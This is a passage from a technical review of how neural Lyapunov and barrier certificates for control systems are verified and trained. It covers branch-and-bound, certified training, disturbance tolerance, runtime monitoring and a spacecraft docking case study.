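Splitting the box at x = 2.5 solves the problem. In the lower half, ReLU(x − 2.5) is off and ReLU(x − 2) is at least 0, so the decrease is at least 0.5. In the upper half, both ReLUs are on and the decrease is exactly 1.

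### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound repeats such cuts automatically. α,β-CROWN usually works as follows:

1. Run a gradient attack on the whole box, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
2. Compute a bound for the whole box, and stop if this proves the condition.
3. Otherwise cut the box in two and compute a bound for each half.
4. Discard the boxes that pass and keep cutting the others, while also searching them for counterexamples.
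5. Stop when no boxes remain, when a counterexample turns up or when time runs out.

The verifier can choose which variable to cut by multiplying each variable's coefficient in the linear bound by the box's width in that variable and picking the largest product. Easy parts of the region stay in large boxes, while difficult parts are divided into many small ones. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

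α,β-CROWN can also split on a ReLU, proving the condition once with the ReLU on and once with it off. For systems with few state variables, researchers have mostly split the states instead.

The number of boxes limits the method. If a proof requires dividing each variable's range into ten pieces, a verifier that handles a million boxes per second takes one second for six variables and more than 11 days for twelve.

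### Putting the conditions to the verifier

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes of states, but a Lyapunov condition applies to a region such as V(x) < ρ, which can have any shape. Li and colleagues therefore put a box around the region and require one of two alternatives at every state x in the box:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the region; or
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and the next state x' is still in the box.

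The positive number κ sets how fast V must fall. If V is also zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, every trajectory that starts with V below ρ converges.

The decrease condition of a filtered reach-while-avoid certificate has the same form. At every state x, at least one of four alternatives must hold: x is in the goal, x is unsafe, N(x) is above β, or the step from x meets the requirements. The verifier passes a box when it can show that one alternative holds throughout the box. If different alternatives hold at different states in the box, the verifier has to split it further.

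The tutorial defines barrier functions in continuous time, using a function h that is zero or more on the states to be kept safe. Wherever h is zero or more, its rate of change is at least −c·h, for some positive constant c. The limit on how fast h can fall therefore shrinks as h approaches zero, and h never drops below zero.

The condition for a control barrier function is weaker, requiring only that some permitted action keeps h from falling too fast. When the action enters the equations linearly, the best action is always at a corner of the permitted range, so with two thrusters the verifier only has to compare four actions.

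### Larger barrier networks

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) tested how far this approach extends to larger networks. Their systems have two to four state variables, and their networks use tanh, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU.

In continuous time, the condition involves the network's slope, which is a product with one factor per layer. A standard trick gives a linear lower bound on a product pq. If p and q are both at least 1, then (p − 1)(q − 1) is at least 0, so pq is at least p + q − 1. This bound is exact when p or q is 1, but at p = 2 and q = 3 it gives 4 instead of 6. Using smaller regions reduces the error.

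Vertovec and colleagues also replace the physics with a linear function plus a bound on the error, so they only need to check a linear inequality in each region. They divide the states into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and split an undecided region at its longest edge. They reject the candidate if the opposite bounds show that the condition fails in a region.

They verified all six networks completely on a desktop computer with a GTX 1060 graphics card. Each row of the table covers a different system.

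| Units per layer | Regions | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

On the networks where dReal finished, the new method was more than 300 times faster. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region, compared with 0.7 for the network in the last row, but it took less time overall because that network needed 331 times as many regions.

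These times exclude training. The certificates prove safety but not that the system reaches a goal, and Vertovec and colleagues leave reach-and-avoid tasks to future work. The condition also contains no neural controller.

### Training a network to be easy to prove

A certificate can be valid and still take a long time to verify. The bend in the line example violates no condition, so a counterexample-guided loop would not remove it, but it forces the verifier to make an extra cut. Certified training removes such obstacles by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss. If the certificate is x + w·ReLU(x − 2), the best bound over the whole box is 0.5 − 0.5w, which falls short of the target by 0.5w. Training on this shortfall reduces w and straightens the bend.

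This works because the bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so a training program can follow their gradient. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, applied the idea to Lyapunov functions and controllers:

1. Divide the region of interest into a grid of boxes.
2. For each box, compute an upper bound on the worst violation. Add it to the loss if it is positive, along with the worst violation that a gradient attack finds there.
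3. After each pass through the boxes, cut every unproved box in two, along the variable that lowers the loss most.
4. When training ends, run α,β-CROWN to complete the proof, starting from the boxes that training has already cut.

Shi and colleagues add a penalty when too few sampled states have V below ρ, because training could otherwise raise V above ρ almost everywhere.

The table compares their proof times with those of Yang and colleagues, who trained with gradient attacks. The last column gives the size of the certified region relative to Yang and colleagues' region.

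| System | Variables | Yang and colleagues | Certified training | Certified training, reusing boxes | Relative region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 |
| Path tracking, small steering limit | 2 | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 1.3 |
| Pendulum, sensor readings only | 4 | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | – | 68 s | 2.7 s | – |
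| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 109 s | 16 s | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 144 s | 49 s | 16.5 |
| Planar quadrotor, sensor readings only | 8 | 8.9 hours | Over 12 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 |

Most of the improvement on the six-variable quadrotor came from the networks, since the proof took only 144 seconds even when the verifier started from a single box. On the eight-variable quadrotor, the proof finished only when the verifier reused the training boxes. The verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes, nearly a million per second.

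Some of this work moves from the proof into training. Training took 1.5 hours for the six-variable quadrotor, and the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. For the eight-variable quadrotor, training took two hours, and training and proof together took 2.8 hours, compared with the 8.9 hours Yang and colleagues needed for the proof alone. On smaller systems, certified training often took longer than theirs. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports a smaller, fivefold speed-up for verifying a planar quadrotor, so the gain probably depends on which trained models are compared.

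Shi and colleagues did not test more than eight variables, and they expect that a proof may become impossible when there are too many. They suggest splitting on ReLUs during training as one way to handle more variables.

### Later work on tighter bounds

Several papers from 2026 take the same approach. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains barrier functions on whole sets of states until the loss reaches zero, at which point the network is a valid certificate. As in the method of Kong and colleagues, no separate proof is needed.

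*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses smooth networks with a known limit on their curvature to get tighter bounds. The verifier can then approximate the condition with a linear function around the centre of a box. The error is at most proportional to the square of the box's width, so halving the width cuts the error bound to a quarter.

Some methods need more computation as the dimension grows, even for a single box. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, prove that trajectories in a region converge towards one another. Their test needs 2ⁿ corner checks for n state variables, which is 64 for six variables and more than a million for 20. They run these checks in parallel on a graphics processor.

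*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reports experiments with up to 72 dimensions. Its method bounds the states that a robot can reach over a limited time from a small set around its current state. This avoids having to cover a whole region with boxes, but the guarantee holds only for that limited time.

### Avoiding the verifier in monotone systems

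General verifiers need so many boxes partly because they use very few assumptions about the physics. For monotone systems, Alavi and colleagues avoid such verifiers by using the barrier functions described earlier, which need checks at only two corners of each box.

In one of their examples, a motorway has 1,000 sections, each starting with a traffic density between 0 and 5. A state is unsafe if any section's density exceeds 40. The initial set has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, but V is highest where every section is at 5, so one check covers the whole set. The unsafe set has 1,000 lowest corners, each with one section at 40 and the others empty, so 1,000 checks cover it.

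The number of checks can therefore grow in proportion to the number of variables. Ten of the experiments used seven more samples than variables. On a population model, the time rose only from 5.2 seconds with two variables to 10.1 seconds with 100. Fossil took 47.5 seconds with two variables and did not finish within 12 hours with three. Fossil does not use monotonicity, so the comparison mostly measures how much that assumption helps.

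The method depends on several conditions:

- The system must be monotone, and the user has to know this from the physics, because the method doesn't use the equations.
- Raising a variable must never turn an unsafe state into a safe one.
- A simulator must give the correct next state for any state and input that the program chooses.
- For the number of simulator queries to grow only in proportion to the number of variables, the number of boxes must not grow with it.

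The last condition can fail even for small systems. Alavi and colleagues needed 103,000 boxes for a traffic model with only two variables when they checked one step at a time. Applying k-induction to the certificate often allows larger boxes, because V can then rise temporarily. For the 1,000-section motorway, the team set k to 50,000.

Alavi and colleagues proved that, under the first two conditions, a safe system always has a monotone certificate, so restricting the certificate to monotone functions excludes no safe system that meets them. Training may still fail to find that certificate.

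### Cutting inside or outside the proof

The table compares these methods with the chains and component certificates of the earlier sections.

| Method | What it splits | What it retrains after a failure | Networks in a decrease query | More state variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate, branch-and-bound | States, inside the proof | Nothing if the bounds were loose; both networks if the certificate is false | Controller once, certificate twice | Boxes can multiply exponentially |
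| Certified training | States, in training and in the proof | Both networks | Controller once, certificate twice | Boxes can still multiply exponentially |
| Chain of certificates | States, into separately trained stages | The failed stage | The same, plus the previous certificate twice from stage 1 | Every stage still covers all variables |
| Component certificates | Variables | The affected subsystems, or all if trained together | Networks of a subsystem and its neighbours | More checks, but not larger ones if links are few |
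| Monotone certificates | States, with two corners per box | The certificate, and the controller if there is one | No verifier query | Checks can grow in proportion |

A cut inside the proof takes far less computation than a new stage because it needs no training. But it can't repair a false certificate or let a small network represent a more complicated function. A new stage adds new weights and a new controller, though it also makes the query larger and takes hours to train.

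The way an attempt fails therefore suggests what to try next. If the verifier runs out of time without finding a counterexample, the bounds may be too loose, and a stronger verifier or certified training may be enough. If the verifier keeps finding real counterexamples, better bounds alone won't help, but the designer can train for longer, use a larger network or divide the task into stages.

In the docking study, the single certificates on the smallest square failed their checks because they were false. A faster verifier would have rejected the same candidates, though it would have left time for more training rounds. Certified training might have needed fewer rounds, since its loss covers the states between samples.

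The two strategies can also be combined. α,β-CROWN could in principle check each stage of a chain, with the previous certificate network included in the condition. Certified training could make each stage easier to prove.

None of these studies compares a chain of certificates with a single certificate and a stronger verifier on the same task. Times from different studies can't settle the question, even when the verifier and the type of system match. Using α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues needed 21 hours in 2025 to verify a cart balancing a pole, and Shi and colleagues needed 68 seconds. But one model was in continuous time and the other in discrete time, and the networks and certified regions also differed. The docking times are even harder to compare, because they include training and come from a different verifier. A fair test would run both strategies on the docking task, with the same machine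 and the same total time for training and proof.

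## What does the finished proof guarantee, and what was given up to get it?

The largest docking proof by Mandal and colleagues applies when the deputy starts at rest with x and y between −11 and 11 metres and moves exactly as the model predicts. It guarantees that five controllers and the rule for switching between them bring the deputy into the docking square after finitely many steps, and that the deputy obeys the speed limit at every step until then. A real spacecraft would not meet all of the proof's conditions.

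### What the docking proof covers and omits

The proof covers only the controllers that came out of the training loop, not the benchmark's original controller or the one ordinary reinforcement learning produced at the start. The switching rule depends on the certificates, so the spacecraft would have to run four of the five certificate networks on board.

The initial set contains only states with zero velocity, so it excludes a deputy that starts at one millimetre per second. The guarantee may still cover such a start, because it applies from every state in a safe region, and the safe regions include the moving states that trajectories pass through. An operator can check a particular starting state by computing V at that state, but Mandal and colleagues do not report how far the safe regions extend to other velocities.

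The proof checks the speed limit only at the end of each time step. In this task, the deputy could exceed the limit between checks by about half a millimetre per second. Under constant thrust, its velocity changes almost linearly during each one-second step, so its speed is highest at the start or end of the step, and the limit changes by only 0.002 metres per second for each metre of distance. The omission would matter more for a fast vehicle, which could pass through a thin obstacle between checks.

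The deputy reaches the docking square at a speed of at most about 0.2 metres per second. At that speed it could cross the square in 3.5 seconds and leave, and no condition in the certificate prevents this.

The model is an approximation that assumes a constant mass and thrusters that deliver exactly the requested force. The proof also applies only to the equations entered into the verifier. In the paper's appendix, the formula for the next velocity along x contains the position x where the current velocity belongs, and one thrust in place of the other. Under this formula, one newton of thrust along x would produce a velocity of more than 160 metres per second after one step. This is almost certainly a misprint, because no controller could dock under it, but a verifier can't detect such an error in its input.

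The simplified goal and unsafe sets keep the proof valid for the original task, but they rule out some good controllers. The docking square covers 62 per cent of the original docking circle, so a controller that reaches only the rest of the circle would fail verification. The linear approximation of speed is much less restrictive, because it tightens the speed limit by only about 6 micrometres per second at a speed of 0.2 metres per second.

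### How thin the margins are

The proof only requires V to fall by at least ε = 10⁻⁷ per step, so V could take up to ten million steps to fall by 1, or 116 days at one step per second. A simulated flight lasts about 50 steps. If V fell evenly from 1 to 0 over 50 steps, it would fall by 0.02 per step, or 200,000 times ε.

The true decrease is probably much larger than ε at most states, because training aimed for 10⁻⁴ at the sampled ones. Rerunning the verifier with larger values of ε would show how much margin the certificates have, without retraining.

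Such a small ε also makes the proof sensitive to rounding, because single-precision arithmetic could round the whole decrease away. A verifier that is sound in exact arithmetic can still accumulate errors larger than 10⁻⁷ when it computes with rounded numbers. It might then miss a violation of that size or report one that does not exist.

Rounding can also affect the flight, because the on-board computer compares V with β to decide when to switch controllers. If the exact value of V is slightly above 1 but rounds to 1, the computer switches just outside the region where the next controller's proof applies. A designer could prevent this by training each later stage to reach a slightly smaller region, such as the states where the previous certificate is at most 0.999.

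The buffer between β and α adds no protection in a filtered certificate. The verifier checks directly that the next state is outside the unsafe set, so a state extremely close to that set passes, and a small disturbance could push the system into it.

### Certificates that tolerate disturbances

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, build a margin for such disturbances into the certificate. They assume that something may shift the state after every step, in any direction, by at most δ. In their experiments, δ limits the shift in each coordinate. For every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, and every state y within δ of the predicted next state, they require

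V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε.

The original argument for success then still works, because the actual next state is always one of the states y. The guarantee involves no probabilities and holds even for the worst possible sequence of disturbances.

A certificate that satisfies the ordinary decrease condition already tolerates some disturbance. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of V, its steepest slope. If V falls by at least ε at the predicted next state, it falls by at least ε − Lδ at every state within δ of it. The guarantee therefore survives any disturbance with

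δ < ε/L.

In the example on a line, V = |x| has L = 1 and falls by 0.5 per step, so the guarantee holds under any disturbance smaller than 0.5. With δ = 0.3, V still falls by at least 0.2 per step, and the bound on the number of steps rises from 8 to 20. With δ = 0.5, the disturbance could hold the system in place forever by canceling every step.

A filtered certificate needs two further checks because V is discontinuous at the edges of the goal and unsafe sets, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant there. The verifier must show that no state within δ of the predicted next state is unsafe. It also can't exempt a step just because the predicted next state is in the goal, since a disturbance might push the system back out.

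Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training a certificate to tolerate larger disturbances:

- **Attack.** A gradient attack searches near the predicted next state for the point where V is highest. Training adds a penalty if V has not fallen by ε there. The attack may miss the worst point.
- **Neighbourhood bound.** Training requires a decrease of ε + Lδ at the predicted next state. Zero loss then covers every disturbance up to δ, but only from the sampled states.
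- **Lipschitz cap.** Training keeps L below a chosen cap. It bounds L by multiplying together the most that each layer's weights can stretch a vector. Wang and colleagues search for the smallest cap at which training still succeeds.

They tested these methods on a pendulum and on an easier version of the docking task, in which the deputy starts at rest in [−1, 1] and its speed limit is 0.5 metres per second along each axis instead of about 0.2 overall. They first raised ε until ordinary training could no longer find a certificate, and settled on 0.005 for the pendulum and 0.01 for docking. The docking value is 100,000 times the original study's, so each unit of V allows 100 steps instead of ten million.

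After training ended, the Marabou verifier searched for the largest disturbance that each certificate tolerates. The table gives the main results and the averages of five further runs.

| Training method | Pendulum, main result | Pendulum, mean of five | Docking, main result | Docking, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Attack | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |
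| Neighbourhood bound | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Lipschitz cap | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 4.6 times. This is the relative increase from 0.0015 to 0.0084, a ratio of 5.6, and it is large in good part because the baseline was unusually poor. Over five runs, the best method did slightly less than twice as well as ordinary training on both systems.

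The best docking certificate tolerates, at every step, an error of 1.7 centimetres in each position coordinate and 1.7 centimetres per second in each velocity coordinate. The velocity error is about a fifth of the velocity that one second of full thrust adds along one axis.

The size of ε seems to affect the tolerated disturbance at least as much as the training method does. With the Lipschitz cap, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced the tolerated disturbance from 0.012 to 0.003. Ordinary training with ε = 0.01 gave 0.0086 on average, which is higher than the capped result with ε = 0.001.

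Wang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 flights per model with disturbances chosen to raise V as much as possible at each step. With disturbances of up to 0.03, the ordinary docking controllers succeeded in 41 per cent of flights, the attack-trained ones in 51 per cent, and those from the other two methods in all of them. At 0.05, the attack-trained controllers had the lowest success rate, 17 per cent, so training against disturbances of one size did not protect them against larger ones.

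By this formula, the original docking proof guarantees very little tolerance. The lowest cap that worked in Wang and colleagues' docking experiments was 1, for straight-line distance. If all four coordinates change by δ, the state moves a straight-line distance of 2δ, so the relevant L is 2. With ε = 10⁻⁷, δ can then be at most 0.00000005, or 0.05 micrometres of position error. A thruster that delivers 1 per cent too much force at full thrust changes the velocity by about 800 micrometres per second in one step, which is 16,000 times the allowed δ.

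The real tolerance may be much larger, because the formula assumes the smallest decrease and the steepest slope everywhere. For Wang and colleagues' best docking certificate, the formula gives a tolerance of 0.005, while Marabou verified 0.0172. But nobody has verified such a tolerance for the original certificates, whose L may also be larger than 2.

The guarantee does not cover sensor errors, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. A false reading differs from a disturbance of the next state because it makes the controller choose its action for the wrong state.

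### Continuous time and staying at the goal

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) covers both the time between steps and what happens after arrival, for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. Replacing such a system with a stepwise approximation can change its behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, the state decays at a rate of 0.5 in continuous time and 0.69 in the stepwise version. The docking model avoids this particular error because its steps come from an exact solution of the equations.

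Their certificate, V, is never negative and uses four thresholds, a₂ < b₂ < a₁ < b₁. V is at most a₁ on initial states and at least b₁ on unsafe states, and the states with V at most b₂ lie inside the goal. Wherever V is between a₂ and b₁, its expected rate of change must be negative, even inside the goal. The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − a₁/b₁, and stays there with probability at least 1 − a₂/b₂. For example, the thresholds 0.09, 0.9, 1 and 10 make each probability at least 90 per cent. This certificate covers a longer period, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

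### Checking the certificate during operation

A full proof covers every state in a region, although a single flight visits very few of them. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify a certificate while the system runs, and only near the states it could soon reach. Their monitor repeats three steps:

1. Use the model and the known limits on the control input to compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. This does not require access to the controller.
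2. Verify the certificate's conditions in that region. To save time, the version for ReLU barrier functions does this only if the region touches the unsafe set.
3. If a condition fails, issue a warning so that a backup controller can take over.

Each check must cover enough future time for the system to reach safety, and it must finish before the next observation arrives. For example, if observations arrive every 0.1 seconds and the system needs 5 seconds to reach safety, each check must cover 5.2 seconds.

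Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a satellite rendezvous with six state variables. A conventional verifier could not determine within two hours whether a barrier function with eight layers of 16 units was valid, but the monitor detected violations of it during simulated flights. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when checking 20 seconds ahead.

For another barrier function, which the conventional verifier had already shown to be invalid, the monitor issued warnings on 5 of 323 flights when it predicted 4 seconds ahead, and on 181 when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that a condition fails somewhere in the predicted region, but the flight itself might still have been safe.

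If there is no warning, an operator can claim that the certificate holds for the next few seconds of this flight, provided the model's predictions are correct. This guarantee is much weaker than one that the spacecraft will dock. It also requires a backup controller that can act in time, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the backup may not do so near the edge of the safe region.

The violations a monitor finds can also serve as extra training data for repairing the certificate. Henzinger and colleagues propose this but leave it to future work. A repaired certificate would be a new candidate, so it would need its own proof or continued monitoring.

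The docking certificates allow a simpler check. After each step, the on-board computer can evaluate the active certificate at the measured state. If V is at most β and the state is not unsafe, the guarantee applies again from that state, regardless of any disturbance that just occurred. If V has risen while the deputy is still outside the stage's goal, the model or the measurement was wrong.

### Reusing a certificate after a local change

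A proof can also become outdated, for example when someone spills water in one room of a warehouse where a robot works. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to keep part of a probabilistic guarantee without retraining. The change must affect only a known set of states, but how it affects them can be unknown.

The proof starts from the certificate V of Žikelić and colleagues, which guarantees success with probability at least 1 − 1/λ when V is at least λ on unsafe states. Let m be the lowest value of V in the changed set. If m is at least 1, the new guaranteed probability is the lower of 1 − 1/λ and 1 − 1/m.

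The argument treats the changed states as unsafe. V still falls on average everywhere else, so the probability of ever reaching a state where V is m or more is at most 1/m, whatever happens in the changed set. The same certificate can't give a better guarantee without more information, because the system might get stuck as soon as it enters the changed set.

In the noisy version of the line example, V(x) = 3^(2|x| − 8) gave a guarantee of 88.9 per cent. Suppose the ground becomes icy wherever |x| is at least 4.5. V is at least 3 there, so the guarantee falls to 66.7 per cent. If the ice instead begins at |x| = 3.5, V is only 1/3 at the edge of the ice, so no guarantee remains.

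Lutz and colleagues tested the reuse of old certificates on the Nine Rooms task, with unknown changes in one room at a time. Training a new certificate from scratch took 15 minutes on average, and reusing the old one took about a thousandth of the computation. To choose a route across all the rooms, the method recalculates each edge's guarantee and picks the path whose guarantees have the highest product. The guarantee for that path averaged 38 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for certificates trained from scratch and 42 per cent for certificates retrained from the old ones.

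Reuse worked less well when the changed room was next to the target. The guarantee then averaged 24 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after retraining from the old certificates. The old certificates for the last part of the route had low values even in rooms the robot had no reason to enter, so a change in one of those rooms reduced the guarantee unnecessarily.

A similar rule applies to a single deterministic certificate if the change lies outside the goal. Every starting state in the safe region where V is below m keeps its full guarantee, because V only falls on the way to the goal, so the system never reaches the changed states.

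### Checking the whole argument by machine

In a certificate proof, a verifier proves inequalities about the networks, and people then show on paper that these inequalities imply the desired behaviour. That argument can contain mistakes too, especially in a chain with several controllers and goals. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem prover to check it. The paper connects four theorem provers to neural network verification through a language called Vehicle. The user states the network's required property once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou and an assumption for the theorem prover.

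In their first example, a neural network steers a car in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. If the current reading s and the previous reading r both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output u must satisfy

|u + 2s − r| < 1.25.

Marabou checks this property of the network. Daggitt and colleagues then proved by induction, in each of the four theorem provers, that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road forever. Unlike the docking proof, this one allows for disturbances and sensor errors within stated limits.

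The second example is a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The patient's drug concentration changes continuously between doses. The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak stays within a safe limit. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq shows that the concentration is then safe at every moment, for any number of doses. The proof requires doses to be at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to peak.

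The theorem prover accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle would carry over into the final theorem. Daggitt and colleagues also had to adapt the dosing property because Marabou handles strict inequalities poorly. They expect that verifiers will eventually produce proofs that a theorem prover can check.

In the docking study, a theorem prover could confirm the argument about switching controllers. It could also catch some errors in the model, such as the misprinted formula, which doesn't keep the velocity unchanged when the time step is zero. But it can't enlarge ε or show that a real spacecraft follows the equations.

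### Guarantees from samples

The methods above need a model, and one may not exist. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) instead train a certificate, V, on recorded trajectories. They draw starting states at random, follow each trajectory for a fixed number of steps T, and train V to meet the conditions along all of them. They then bound the probability that V fails on a new trajectory whose starting state comes from the same distribution.

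The bound gives a stronger guarantee when fewer of the recorded trajectories were needed to produce V. If 10 out of 1,000 would have led to the same V, the other 990 in effect serve as a test of it. The bound does not directly depend on the number of state variables.

The certificate covers a fixed horizon of T steps, so V must fall fast enough to reach the goal's level within that time. For example, if V is at most 0 on initial states, the goal's level is −1, and T is 200, V must fall by more than 0.005 per step. Another condition limits how much V can rise after the system reaches the goal, so the system also stays out of the unsafe set until step T.

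The result supports a claim such as "with high confidence, at most 1 per cent of starts drawn from this distribution will fail within T steps". It doesn't rule out failure from any particular start, and it doesn't apply if the starts come from a different distribution.

Simulating flights and counting failures supports a similar claim without a certificate, and works for controllers of any size. If n independent flights all succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that fewer than one flight in a million fails would therefore take about three million successful flights.

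The claim also covers only the kind of disturbance the tester simulates. When Wang and colleagues applied random disturbances of up to 0.05, every docking controller, including the ordinarily trained ones, succeeded in every flight. But deliberately chosen disturbances of up to 0.03 made the ordinarily trained controllers fail in 59 per cent of flights.
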